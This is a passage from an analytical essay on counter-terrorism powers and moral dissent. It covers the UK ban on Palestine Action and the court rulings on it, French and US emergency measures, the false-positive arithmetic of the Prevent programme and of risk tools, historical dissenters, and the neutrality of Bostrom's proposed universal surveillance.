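The government's experts relied on three attacks. In 2022, activists did more than £1 million of damage at a Thales factory in Glasgow, including to submarine parts, and threw smoke bombs and pyrotechnics where staff were evacuating. In June 2024, masked activists broke into Instro Precision, an Elbit subsidiary in Kent. Prosecutors said the activists overwhelmed a guard with fireworks and caused more than £1 million of damage, according to The Times of Israel's *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company* (2026).

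The third and most violent attack came in August 2024, when activists drove a prison van into Elbit's site at Filton, near Bristol. One of them hit a police sergeant with a sledgehammer as she knelt to arrest another activist, fracturing her spine. The judge, quoted in HR NEWS's *Britain's Crackdown on Palestine Solidarity*, called this "extreme and gratuitous violence against a vulnerable police officer", but accepted that the activists had not intended to strike any guards when they entered.

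In May 2025 Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, accepted advice to ban Palestine Action but waited for more information. On 20 June activists broke into the air base at Brize Norton and sprayed paint on two military planes, and she confirmed the ban the same day. The Times of Israel puts the damage at £7 million, while UA.News' *Palestine Action challenges ban in UK Supreme Court* reports an earlier estimate of £1.7 million and a possible final figure of £15 million.

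Cooper's advisers counted 158 actions since August 2024, 28 of which had caused significant damage. Counter-terrorism police complained that prosecuting individuals left the leaders, money and training in place, and said a ban would let them "disrupt, deconstruct and prosecute" the whole network. The group's *Underground Manual* told readers to form secret cells and recommended sledgehammers. But the advisers told Cooper they knew of no organisation Britain had banned for damaging property.

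Parliament voted on banning Palestine Action and two white supremacist groups in a single order, so members could not reject one ban without rejecting all three. The order took effect on 5 July.

### The people who broke in and the people who held signs

The people accused of damage or violence faced ordinary criminal charges for things they did before the ban. In June 2026 a judge jailed four activists for the Filton raid and found that their crimes had a "terrorist connection", which makes a sentence heavier. On 3 December a jury convicted eight others of burglary and criminal damage at Instro Precision. It also convicted six of them of violent disorder.

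Police have arrested far more people for expressing support for Palestine Action. HR NEWS cites Home Office figures of more than 3,600 such arrests in the year to June 2026. Defend Our Juries, which organises the protests, counted about 4,200 by early November. Many of those arrested sat in public squares with signs reading "I oppose genocide. I support Palestine Action." On 9 August 2025 London police arrested more than 500 people at one protest, about half of them aged 60 or over. Most knew they were breaking the law and hoped that mass arrests would make the ban unworkable. By June 2026 more than 700 cases were waiting in the criminal courts.

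Police also arrested people who had not broken the law. In Leeds they arrested Jon Farley, a retired teacher, for holding up a cartoon about the ban from the satirical magazine *Private Eye*. They soon dropped the case.

Cooper's advisers had predicted that the penalties would "deter rather than embolden individuals". Thousands of people then volunteered for arrest, though nobody knows how many others the penalties deterred. The ban has not ended this kind of sabotage. UA.News reports that a new group, People Against Genocide, said it had smashed equipment at a defence company in Hertfordshire. There might have been more attacks without the ban, but the government has not shown this.

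### What the courts decided

Ammori challenged the ban before it took effect.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2025 | High Court and Court of Appeal | Both refused to suspend the ban while her case went ahead |
| 30 July 2025 | High Court | Let her challenge the ban on two grounds |
| 17 October 2025 | Court of Appeal | Upheld her right to a full hearing and added two grounds |
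| 13 February 2026 | High Court | Ruled the ban unlawful but left it in force |
| 15 June 2026 | Court of Appeal | Ruled the ban lawful |
| 4–5 November 2026 | Supreme Court | Heard her appeal but had not ruled by 3 December |

In July 2025 the High Court judge thought the harm from a temporary ban did not outweigh the public interest in keeping it. The government then argued that Ammori should ask the home secretary to lift the ban before going to court. According to LexisNexis' *Alternative remedy rejected* (2025), the Court of Appeal held in October that such a request was not an adequate substitute for judicial review of the original decision.

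The High Court's *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) found the ban on Palestine Action unlawful for two reasons. First, very few of the group's actions amounted to terrorism, ordinary criminal law could deal with those, and they had "not yet reached the level, scale and persistence" to justify a ban. Second, Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, had broken her own policy by counting the extra police powers as a reason to ban the group. The judges objected that police would gain those powers against any group she was able to ban.

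Although the High Court ruled the ban on Palestine Action unlawful, it said that the group promoted its cause through crime and that its methods were not civil disobedience. Doughty Street Chambers' *proscription of palestine action ruled unlawful* explains that the court also gave little weight to the people arrested for holding supportive banners, because they knew or ought to have known that the group was banned. The court gave more weight to the loss of peaceful protest under the group's name and of lawful speech by people who had become cautious.

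In June the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. It said the home secretary could consider how useful a ban would be, which would not always favour imposing one. A ban would achieve little, for instance, against a group whose members nearly all lived abroad. The judges also gave her wide latitude on national security because she has expert advice and answers to Parliament. They accepted that the ban would deter many people from expressing pro-Palestinian views, but thought the risk of future attacks outweighed this because the group's actions were becoming more serious. They also criticised the High Court for relying on the word "yet". Justice Sanford had reasoned similarly in 1925, when he argued that a state may put out a spark before it becomes a fire.

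Judges have good reason to defer to the home secretary on the chance of another raid, because she sees intelligence that they may not fully understand. But she has no special expertise in how much harm is done when lawful protesters stay silent. The Court of Appeal judged that harm for itself, but it had to weigh it against a danger that it had largely left her to assess.

The judges also doubted that ordinary policing would be enough, because detecting a planned crime depends on skill, resources and "sometimes, fortune" (quoted in UK Human Rights Blog, *Secretary of State for the Home Department v R (Ammori)*, 2026). If police could reliably detect planned break-ins, they would have less reason to punish opinions. Better surveillance of the saboteurs could therefore help the people holding signs, provided the government then lifted the ban.

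At the Supreme Court, Ammori's lawyer, Raza Husain, said that only three of Palestine Action's 385 actions in five years had met the definition of terrorism. That proportion proves little, because it would be the same for a group that held 382 peaceful marches and bombed three trains. Liberty's *Counter-terrorism / Terrorism offences* notes that the High Court never said what proportion would be enough. Husain's better argument concerned the nature of the three attacks. He said Palestine Action was the first of nearly 100 banned organisations that the government had banned solely for serious property damage. Amnesty International UK and Liberty (2026) had similarly told the Court of Appeal that the attacks lay at the "outer margins of a very broad definition of terrorism".

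### Is destroying property peaceful dissent?

Defenders of the ban say it has nothing to do with peaceful dissent. People who smash a company's machines are trying to force it to close, whether or not anyone agrees with them. Staff who hear masked strangers breaking in at night cannot know that the intruders mean only to damage equipment. At Filton, a police officer was badly hurt. Jewish organisations told the Supreme Court that their community was "especially vulnerable" to the group's violence, which they said had spread to Jewish businesses. Mill and Popper would have allowed the state to punish the raids.

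Husain replied that the suffragettes had used comparable or more extreme tactics, according to Yeni Safak's *Palestine Action challenges UK terror ban at Supreme Court*. The Court of Appeal had already rejected the comparison, saying that the suffragettes operated "transparently in the open". That is true of their marches, but they carried out much of their 1912–14 arson and bombing campaign secretly at night. The Terrorism Act would clearly have covered their February 1913 bombing, which blew up part of a house that builders were finishing for David Lloyd George, a senior minister.

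The British government jailed suffragettes, raided their offices and banned some of their meetings, but it did not make it a crime to express support for them. Historians disagree about whether the suffragettes' bombings helped or delayed votes for women, which Parliament first granted in 1918. Most suffrage campaigners belonged to peaceful organisations that a ban on the militants would not have covered. A ban might have helped these organisations by removing an embarrassment, or it might have frightened their members too.

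The defenders' argument justifies jailing people for raids better than it justifies jailing a pensioner for holding a sign, unless the sign helps cause another raid. The government answers that public support brings a group recruits and money. This is plausible, but Justice Breyer objected in the *Holder* case that such arguments have no natural stopping point.

### French climate activists under the state of emergency

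On 13 November 2015, Islamic State attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris. The government declared a state of emergency, which let officials confine people to a particular town without a judge's prior approval. Two weeks later, as Paris prepared to host a United Nations climate conference, officials used this power on 24 climate activists. The activists typically had to report to the police three times a day and stay indoors at night until the conference ended.

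Officials said that some activists were planning violent protests, and that the police were too busy guarding against terrorism to deal with riots as well. Nobody accused the activists of links to Islamic State. On 11 December the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, accepted the officials' reasoning and held that the danger a person posed did not have to be the danger that had caused the emergency.

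The state of emergency lasted almost two years. Amnesty International reported in May 2017 that officials had used it to ban 155 public gatherings and to keep named people away from protests 639 times, mostly protests against a new employment law. Before it ended in November 2017, Parliament made versions of the search and confinement powers permanent. The new law limited these powers to preventing terrorism, so officials could not have used it to confine the climate activists in the same way.

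### The American memorandum of September 2025

On 25 September 2025, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on "domestic terrorism and organized political violence", ordering the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate networks behind political violence, including their funders. According to the memorandum, the ideas that unite violent groups include anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and "extremism on migration, race, and gender". Its list of terrorist acts for prosecutors to prioritize includes trespass and civil disorder.

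A memorandum cannot create a crime, and Congress has given no official the power to ban a domestic group. American law also defines domestic terrorism more narrowly than British law, because the acts must endanger human life. But investigators do not need a ban to question people, examine their finances or keep files on them. Most people who oppose capitalism are peaceful, so using such beliefs to find suspects would produce many false positives, as COINTELPRO did.

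In October 2025, prosecutors in Texas brought terrorism charges over a July attack on an immigration detention centre in which a gunman wounded a police officer. In December, Attorney General Pam Bondi issued instructions for carrying out the memorandum. The instructions told the FBI to compile a list of groups that may be involved in domestic terrorism. A group may not know it is on the list, and it has no ban to challenge in court.

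The government has clearer powers over foreign groups. In November 2025 it listed four European antifascist groups as terrorist organisations, and in August 2026 it added Palestine Action. The ban on supporting such organisations, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Holder*, now covers all five.

### How mission creep works

Mission creep starts easily when a law's definition is broader than the danger legislators had in mind. British legislators were thinking mainly of bombers when they passed the Terrorism Act 2000, but their wording also covered people who damage property with sledgehammers. ICLR's *Palestine Action proscription judicial review* records that, before the act, the government noted it might face pressure to "target organisations that it might not regard as terrorist". It called the arguments finely balanced and went ahead. A law limited to weapons that could kill thousands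 of people would not have covered Palestine Action.

Emergency powers also tend to remain in force after the emergency ends. Britain's modern power to ban terrorist groups dates from 1974, when Parliament passed a law days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham. The law's title described its provisions as temporary, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing them until it passed a permanent act in 2000. By then officials had long used the power, and anyone who wanted to abolish it had to argue that the country would be safe without it.

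Once a power exists, using it again takes little effort. Banning Palestine Action took a short order and two votes in one week, whereas a new law against sabotaging arms factories would have needed months of debate over its scope. In France, officials confined activists because it saved police time.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. The Court of Appeal wrote a closed judgment about evidence that Ammori was not allowed to see. Lawyers with security clearance could challenge that evidence for her, but they could not ask her whether it was true. French officials relied on unsigned intelligence notes, which gave the activists little that they could rebut.

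Officials also have more to fear from doing too little than from doing too much. Suppose a minister is considering 50 disruptive groups, one of which will kill somebody next year. If she bans none of them, journalists will ask why she ignored the warnings. If she bans all 50 and nobody dies, the 49 harmless groups cannot prove that they were harmless. This is an inference from incentives, and there is no measurement of it in any of the three cases. Cooper's advisers did warn her that a ban might inhibit lawful protest, so officials don't ignore that risk entirely.

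### Powers that courts or legislatures removed

Governments do not inevitably extend terrorism powers beyond their original purpose. For 25 years British governments had a definition of terrorism that covered sabotage, and they banned no group for sabotage alone, although animal rights and environmental activists damaged a lot of property in that time.

Another part of the Terrorism Act let police stop and search people without suspecting them of anything. In 2003 officers used it on Kevin Gillan, who was on his way to protest at an arms fair in London, and on Pennie Quinton, a journalist covering the protest. British courts upheld the searches, but in 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the power was too broad. Government figures showed that police had carried out about 100,000 such searches in 2009–10, none of which led to an arrest for terrorism. A new government suspended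 the power in the summer of 2010, and Parliament repealed it in 2012. Gillan and Quinton had been able to turn to a court outside the country, and the figures made it hard to argue that the searches kept anyone safe.

In the United States, the law behind the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records had an expiry date. This was decisive, because supporters of the power had to win a vote in Congress to keep it. After Snowden revealed the programme, an official review board found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended bulk collection in 2015, when the law came up for renewal, and let the underlying power lapse in 2020.

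French courts became stricter with the government as the emergency went on. In June 2017 the Constitutional Council struck down the power that officials had used to keep opponents of the employment law away from protests, because officials could use it without showing a threat to public order. In 2023 the Council of State considered a case much like Palestine Action's. The government had dissolved Les Soulèvements de la Terre ("Earth Uprisings"), an environmental movement that encouraged people to sabotage reservoirs and factories. The judges agreed that the movement had incited violence against property, but they annulled the dissolution as disproportionate after looking at the actual effects of that incitement. On the same day they upheld the dissolution of three other groups.

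## Can authorities tell moral innovators from dangerous people in advance?

A home secretary who bans a group can cite what its members have already done. Officials trying to stop a catastrophe would have to identify the dangerous person before he acts, when most of the evidence is what he reads, says and buys. Britain has attempted something like this since 2003 through Prevent, a government programme meant to stop people becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. If officials could identify dangerous people accurately, they could leave peaceful moral innovators alone, and much of the conflict between security and moral progress would disappear.

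### How Prevent selects people

Since 2015 the law has required British schools, universities, health services, councils and prisons to try to keep people from becoming involved in terrorism. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) describes the procedure. A teacher who is worried about a pupil discusses the concern with the school's safeguarding lead and, if still worried, sends the police a referral form. Specialist officers then judge how susceptible the pupil is to radicalisation and how likely they are to commit or support terrorism.

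The officers may close the case or pass it to a Channel panel, a local committee that can include police, social workers, teachers and mental health staff. A panel that adopts a case can offer mentoring, theological guidance or careers advice. The person, or a parent if the person is under 18, may refuse this support, but the police can go on managing any risk themselves. A referral does not create a criminal record.

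Prevent, the UK's deradicalisation programme, received 10,293 referrals in the year to September 2025, a record and 39 per cent more than the year before (The National's *Record rise in people referred to UK's Prevent deradicalisation programme*, 2026). Channel panels discussed 2,159 cases and adopted 1,810, and 56 per cent of the people in adopted cases consented to support (ASIS International's *Prevent program referrals*). More than a third of all referrals were for children aged 11 to 15.

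Police judged 78 per cent of the referrals ineligible for Channel, usually because they saw no risk of radicalisation, according to the National Audit Office's *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high*. This figure is only a rough measure of false positives. Police sent most of the closed cases on to other services, so many of these people did need some kind of help, and officers closed a few cases because the person already seemed too dangerous for Prevent.

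### The Southport attacker and the wrongly referred

On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, stabbed three girls to death at a dance class in Southport and tried to kill ten other people. Prevent had received three referrals about him between 2019 and 2021. According to a review commissioned by the Home Office and counter-terrorism police, officers judged him unsuitable at the first assessment each time, so no Channel panel considered him. He had shown an interest in terrorist attacks and school shootings, but officers found no fixed ideology. David Anderson, a lawyer who reviewed the case for the government, concluded in *Lessons for Prevent* (2025) that the police had taken none of the three opportunities Rudakubana's school gave them.

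Nobody knows whether a mentor would have changed him. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP David Amess in 2021, did take part in Prevent as a teenager.

Other people should never have come to the attention of counter-terrorism police. Rahmaan Mohammadi, a teenager in Luton, said his school referred him after he wore "Free Palestine" badges and asked to raise money for children in Gaza. In 2019 an after-school club referred a four-year-old who had been talking about the video game Fortnite when he said his father kept guns and bombs in a shed. In 2020 the High Court ruled that London's police had acted unlawfully by keeping records on a 16-year-old years after officers had closed his case. He had been referred when he was 11.

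The clearest example involving a political movement is a guide to extremism that counter-terrorism police in south-east England issued in 2019. It listed Extinction Rebellion, a nonviolent climate group, alongside neo-Nazis and jihadists. The police withdrew the guide in January 2020 after *The Guardian* reported on it, and admitted that including the group was a mistake.

Officials can miss fewer dangerous people by accepting more mistaken referrals, or the reverse. The rise in referrals after Southport may partly reflect teachers and police who did not want to miss the next attacker. An independent commission on counter-terrorism warned against routinely escalating such cases, because few referrals have anything to do with terrorism and practitioners who rely on gut instinct may reinforce stereotypes (FE Week's *Statutory Prevent duty led to over-reporting of referrals in colleges, review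 finds*). More than 800 referrals in the latest year, about 8 per cent, concerned a fascination with extreme violence or mass killing. The National Audit Office found that the Home Office and counter-terrorism police still did not agree on when to send such a person to a Channel panel.

Very few people referred to Prevent go on to commit terrorist offences. Head Topics' *NAO Report Reveals Prevent Scheme Failures and High Crime Rates Among Referrals* reports that 67 people committed or attempted such offences over four years, some of them long after their referral. A minister told the UK Parliament that there were 15,700 referrals in the two years to March 2025 alone, so the true share is probably well below one in 200. Some of the 67 were guilty of possessing documents rather than planning attacks. Prevent may also have diverted people who would otherwise have offended, but the National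 Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) calls it "inherently difficult" to prove that the programme reduces terrorism.

### What studies of risk tools have tested

For about a decade, Channel panels used a list of 22 factors adapted from the Extremism Risk Guidelines, which psychologists had developed for prisoners in England and Wales. The factors include a sense of grievance, a need for identity or excitement, and access to the means of causing harm. The Prevent Assessment Framework replaced this list in 2024.

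In 2019 the Ministry of Justice published a study of the prison version, based on assessments of 171 people convicted of Islamist extremist offences. The researchers examined whether the 22 factors formed coherent groups. They did not test whether the factors predict who will attack, and could not have measured a false-positive rate, because everyone in the sample was a convicted extremist.

A better-studied tool is the TRAP-18, a list of 18 warning signs for lone attackers devised by the American psychologist J. Reid Meloy. In 2016 Meloy and Paul Gill applied it to 111 lone terrorists in Europe and North America and found that most showed at least half of the signs. They did not measure how often other people show them. Later studies compared attackers with people who had not attacked, but some had fewer than 60 subjects, about half of them attackers.

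Such a sample can make a tool look far better than it is in practice. Suppose a test identifies 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else. In a study where half the subjects are attackers, nine out of ten people it flags will be attackers. In a population where one person in a million is an attacker, only about one in 111,000 people it flags will be.

John Monahan, a psychologist who helped develop modern methods of assessing the risk of ordinary violence, concluded in 2012 that researchers had largely failed to find valid risk factors for terrorism beyond trivial ones. An abolitionist in 1835 would have scored highly on all four of the candidates Monahan thought most promising: ideologies, affiliations, grievances and "moral" emotions.

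### The arithmetic of very rare plotters

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At exactly one in a million, there would be 8,000 such people among 8 billion. A test that caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would be much more accurate than any of the tools above, but it would flag 8 million harmless people along with about 7,900 members of the residual.

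The table shows what happens if the test still catches 99 per cent of plotters but makes fewer mistakes about other people.

| Share of harmless people wrongly flagged | Harmless people flagged | Harmless people flagged per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | About 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | About 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | About 10 |

Bostrom's forecast that a terrified public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter therefore depends on an error rate near one in 10,000. He also imagines governments locking people up whenever unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1 per cent chance that they will try to destroy a city. These standards are nearly the same, because a group whose members each have a 1 per cent chance of being plotters contains, on average, 99 harmless people for every plotter. He presents both as things a frightened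 state might do and recommends neither.

Evidence must be about 10,000 times as common among plotters as among other people to raise the probability that someone is a plotter from one in a million to 1 per cent. The imaginary test flags 99 per cent of plotters and 0.1 per cent of other people, so a flag is only 990 times as common among plotters.

Investigators could wrongly flag fewer people by testing twice, much as doctors do when they screen for rare diseases. If the second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the people flagged both times would be about 7,800 plotters and only 8,000 harmless people. But a second officer who looks at the same odd opinions and secrecy will repeat many of the first officer's mistakes.

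The harm also depends on what authorities do to the people they flag. Bostrom mentions a milder policy of barring people under weak suspicion from the equipment and materials they would need to cause harm. Most people would never notice that they could not buy a DNA synthesiser, so an error rate that would be intolerable for imprisonment might be acceptable for this policy.

### Why dissenters are more likely to be flagged by mistake

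A test for dangerous people is more likely to flag moral innovators than other harmless people. Plotters hide their plans, reject rules that nearly everyone accepts and are willing to break the law, so investigators will look for these traits. Many moral innovators have them too. The founders of the Mattachine Society organised in secret cells because their sex lives were illegal. King hid his contact with Levison, which made the FBI more suspicious. After the Münster rebellion, rulers hunted Anabaptists who had renounced violence.

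Suppose one person in 1,000 is a dissenter of this kind, and the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of these dissenters but only 0.1 per cent of other people. Dissenters would then make up about 5 per cent of those wrongly flagged, despite being only 0.1 per cent of the population. Nineteen out of 20 dissenters would not be flagged, but those who were would tend to be the most active, and the rest would see what happened to them.

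Many reformers share none of these traits. The lawyers who proposed in 1955 to drop sodomy from America's model criminal code met openly and broke no law, and no sensible test would have flagged them. Reformers are hardest to tell from dangerous people when the law already treats them as criminals, or when they have no lawful way to change it.

### The militant suffragettes

All of this assumes that moral innovators are harmless people whom officials mistake for dangerous ones. Some of them were dangerous.

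Emmeline Pankhurst founded the Women's Social and Political Union in 1903 to win votes for women. In July 1912 some of its members tried to set fire to a Dublin theatre as the audience was leaving a performance. The prime minister was due to speak there. Early in 1913, chemicals that suffragettes had put in letterboxes burned postal workers in Dundee. That April a court sentenced Pankhurst to three years' penal servitude for inciting the bombing of Lloyd George's house. She said the union respected human life and attacked only property, but fires and bombs put lives at risk whatever the attackers intended.

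The police used what was then advanced surveillance. In 1913 they had a photographer with a long lens secretly take pictures of suffragettes exercising in Holloway prison. They later gave such pictures to museums and galleries so that attendants could recognise women who might attack the exhibits. This was a reasonable precaution. In March 1914 Mary Richardson slashed a Velázquez painting in the National Gallery with a meat chopper.

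The suffragette Mary Richardson was right that women should vote, but a test for dangerous people would also have been correct to flag her. In the 1930s she joined the British Union of Fascists. An official who tried to sort people into innovators and threats could not have classified her accurately, because she belonged in both categories.

Most people who wanted votes for women were easier to classify. The main peaceful suffrage organisation had more than 50,000 members in 1914, and the militants had a few thousand at most. Members of the Women's Tax Resistance League broke the law by refusing to pay taxes but hurt nobody. Officials looking for explosives would have left these women alone, but a search for radical beliefs and contempt for the law might have cast suspicion on all of them.

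### Nelson Mandela

South Africa's government banned the African National Congress (ANC), the main organisation opposing white rule, in April 1960, a few weeks after police shot dead 69 protesters at Sharpeville. Nelson Mandela went into hiding the next year and became the first commander of Umkhonto we Sizwe, an armed group allied to the ANC. The armed group began bombing government buildings and electricity installations in December 1961. Police caught Mandela in August 1962, when he was travelling under a false name and posing as a chauffeur.

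At his trial for sabotage in 1964, Mandela said, "I do not deny that I planned sabotage." He said Umkhonto had chosen sabotage because it offered the best chance of avoiding deaths, but he admitted that its leaders had also prepared for guerrilla war. Documents the police had seized at the group's hideout contained plans to make 210,000 hand grenades, though the accused said nobody had approved a guerrilla campaign. The court sentenced Mandela to life in prison. In 1983, long after he had lost any control over the group, its members set off a car bomb in Pretoria that killed 19 people.

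The US government considered the ANC a terrorist organisation in the 1980s. Mandela became president of South Africa in 1994, after the country's first election open to all races, but he and other ANC members stayed on an American terrorism watch list until July 2008. Until then he needed special permission to enter the United States, where he had addressed Congress in 1990. The listing did him little practical harm, but it shows that an official label can last for years after nearly everyone has stopped believing it.

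Better prediction would not have helped the South African police to treat Mandela justly. If they had known in 1960 that he would organise bombings, they would have arrested him sooner and felt justified. Their mistake was to defend a system that denied most of the population a vote, and information about Mandela's future conduct could not have corrected it.

The ban on the African National Congress helped make Nelson Mandela dangerous. He had opposed apartheid lawfully for years, and he told the court that he and his colleagues turned to violence only after the government had closed every peaceful channel. He had an obvious motive to say so, but the order of events supports his account. A government can punish bombing and still let people campaign for the bombers' cause, which protects reformers without requiring officials to know which of them are right.

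### Looking for materials instead of opinions

Unlike holding an unpopular opinion, preparing to kill thousands of people usually leaves physical evidence. Officials who looked only for such evidence could ignore most of the traits that plotters and dissenters share.

Members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, for example, bought large amounts of chemicals and built a plant near Mount Fuji to make the nerve agent sarin. In 1994 neighbours complained of foul smells, and that November police scientists found sarin residue in soil near the plant. Police were preparing to raid the sect when its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people. Officials needed to act faster on the evidence they had. Sarin residue has almost no innocent explanation, so they could have done this without a theory about which religious beliefs lead to violence.

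The authorities might have learned more about Rudakubana from physical evidence than from his opinions. Officers closed his case for lack of an ideology, but he later bought castor seeds and laboratory equipment online and made ricin, a poison, which police found in his bedroom after the attack. The seeds alone would have been weak evidence, because gardeners buy them too, and the kitchen knife he killed with would have been no evidence of danger at all.

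Looking for materials also fails when the plotter has a legitimate reason to possess them. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, had mailed the anthrax spores that killed five people in 2001. He worked with anthrax every day, so keeping a flask of spores was not suspicious. Some scientists still doubt that he was guilty.

Suffragettes and members of Umkhonto we Sizwe would rightly have failed a search for explosives, but neither group had anything like a sarin factory. A rule limited to weapons that can kill thousands would have left them to the ordinary police.

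Bostrom asks how observable the preparations for building a weapon would be, and whether officials could distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. This depends on the weapon. Enriching uranium takes large, unusual machines that inspectors can look for. But almost every household would have the materials for Bostrom's imaginary glass-and-battery bomb, so officials would have to guess people's intentions instead. Physical evidence is therefore more useful against weapons that are hard to make than in the imagined case that makes universal surveillance seem necessary.

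### Would AI predict better?

An AI system could compare far more purchases, messages and movements than a police officer can, and might detect combinations that an officer would miss. It might also make fewer mistakes about harmless people, including dissenters. If it could show that a teenager with a violent sense of humour was no more likely than his classmates to hurt anyone, he would be better off being assessed by the system than by a nervous teacher.

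But developers usually train such systems on labelled past cases. Nobody has a record of thousands of people who tried to destroy civilisation, so developers would have to use substitutes, such as terrorism convictions or cases that Channel panels adopted. These record what police noticed, what judges punished and what officials found worrying. A system trained on South African police files from 1964 would have scored well on accuracy by flagging Mandela as dangerous.

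In 2016, the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated a version of this problem by giving a commercial crime-prediction algorithm the Oakland police department's records of drug offences. Survey data suggested that people used drugs in most parts of the city, but the police had recorded far more offences in poorer, largely non-white areas. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those areas, where more arrests would have seemed to confirm its predictions.

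Preventive detention would make such errors even harder to find. If officials jail everyone a system flags, nobody learns which of them would have done no harm, and the absence of attacks looks like success. Officials could leave a random sample of flagged people free to check the predictions, but few ministers would take that risk if a flagged person might destroy a city.

The problem is smaller when the label describes a physical fact. For example, biologists can test whether a virus infects human cells. Developers can use results like these to train AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA, without anyone deciding which opinions are extreme.

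## Could universal monitoring against catastrophe be neutral?

Screening orders for synthetic DNA would not stop someone who could build a weapon from household objects. Bostrom has sketched a system that would watch everyone on Earth to guard against such a threat. Could this system prevent mass murder without also favoring one side in moral disputes?

### How the "High-tech Panopticon" would work

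The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the original Panopticon in the eighteenth century, as a prison whose guards could watch any inmate at any time. In Bostrom's version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. He chose the Orwellian name deliberately, to remind readers of the different ways a government could use it. The system has four stages:

1. The tag's cameras and microphones continuously upload encrypted video and sound.
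2. AI software works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.
3. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest someone who ignores repeated warnings.

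People could take the tag off only in places covered by other sensors, including most buildings and vehicles. Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until they were needed for an investigation. Other software and people would watch the officers for signs of abuse.

Bostrom does not estimate what this would cost, but he says that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global GDP. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system would probably pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes and reducing spending on police, courts and prisons. But these savings come from ordinary law enforcement, so a government that used the tags only against weapons of mass destruction would pay the full price and give up most of the savings. It would therefore have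 a financial reason to widen their use.

False alarms would be expensive too. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year, and an officer spent five minutes reviewing each recording, the world would need about 330,000 full-time officers. If it wrongly flagged each person once a day, the world would need about 120 million officers, and the entire $1.1 trillion would pay them only about $9,000 each.

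Bostrom suggests in a note that ordinary citizens could do some of the reviewing. One hundred randomly chosen people would watch an anonymous recording and send it to the authorities if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. This would make it harder for corrupt officials to choose their targets, but it would not protect unpopular people. If one citizen in five found a group's meetings suspicious, panels would forward the recordings more than 99 per cent of the time.

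### Neutral aims and unequal effects

A rule is neutral in aim if nobody means it to favour a moral view, and neutral in effect if it does not in fact favour one. Bostrom's system could easily be neutral in aim, because its designers might want only to stop people from destroying cities and have no view on religion, sex or the treatment of animals.

Universal monitoring would still affect people unequally. Suppose an activist wants to enter a pig farm at night and film the conditions. The farmer's work is legal and widely accepted, so he loses little by being recorded constantly. The activist needs to plan in private and then trespass, and the tag would record both. It would also record whatever she read or typed on her screen, so encryption would not keep it from the authorities. Even if officials promised to act only on evidence of weapons, she would have to trust them to keep that promise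 for as long as the recordings existed.

No rule can be neutral in effect between all moral views. A ban on murder, for example, disadvantages believers in human sacrifice, and few people object to that. A more realistic standard is whether peaceful opponents of present values could still organise and persuade people about as well as they could without the monitoring. Officials might try to meet this standard by acting only on what nearly everyone condemns, by banning materials and acts but not opinions, by requiring several parties to approve each use of the data, or by letting the powers expire.

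### Acting only on what nearly everyone condemns

Bostrom's argument covers only what a very large supermajority strongly condemns. He adds that "power-weighted domestic stakeholders" should condemn it too, meaning influential people's views count for more.

The white southerners who burned abolitionist mail in 1835 would have said that antislavery writing failed this test. Whether it did depends on whose views count. The 1830 census recorded about 581,000 people in South Carolina, of whom 315,000, or 54 per cent, were enslaved. If officials had asked everyone, and enslaved people could have answered safely, probably not even a bare majority would have opposed the abolitionists. But enslaved people could not vote, sit on juries or hold office. Those who had these rights condemned the abolitionists almost unanimously, at least in public.

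Bostrom's wording requires both the whole population and the powerful to disapprove, so an official who followed it faithfully would have delivered the mail. But officials in 1835 would have consulted only the people their society recognised as having a say. Any group whose interests a society ignores could be left out in the same way. Animals and future generations are even harder to include, because nobody can poll them.

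A very high threshold also gives little protection to a new idea, which may start with the support of far less than 1 per cent of the population. Even at its height in 1840, the American Anti-Slavery Society claimed only about 1.2 per cent of the country's 17 million people as members. Surveillance would distort the count as well, since people who expect officials to hear them may condemn whatever they think officials want condemned. The test can show that a power is too broad, if many people openly approve of what it suppresses, but it cannot show that a suppressed view is wrong.

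### Banning materials and acts but not opinions

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure and seal uranium and plutonium without asking engineers their views on nuclear weapons. Such control is neutral between moral views, though not between countries, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only five states as nuclear powers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

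Inspectors can miss materials that a government hides. In the 1980s, Iraq worked on a nuclear bomb at undeclared sites while inspectors checked the declared ones. After this was discovered, many states agreed to give inspectors wider access. Instructions for making weapons raise a different problem, because they are not materials but not quite opinions either.

An American court faced this in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants, not stolen documents. The government relied on a law that makes information about nuclear weapons design "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it, unless officials release it.

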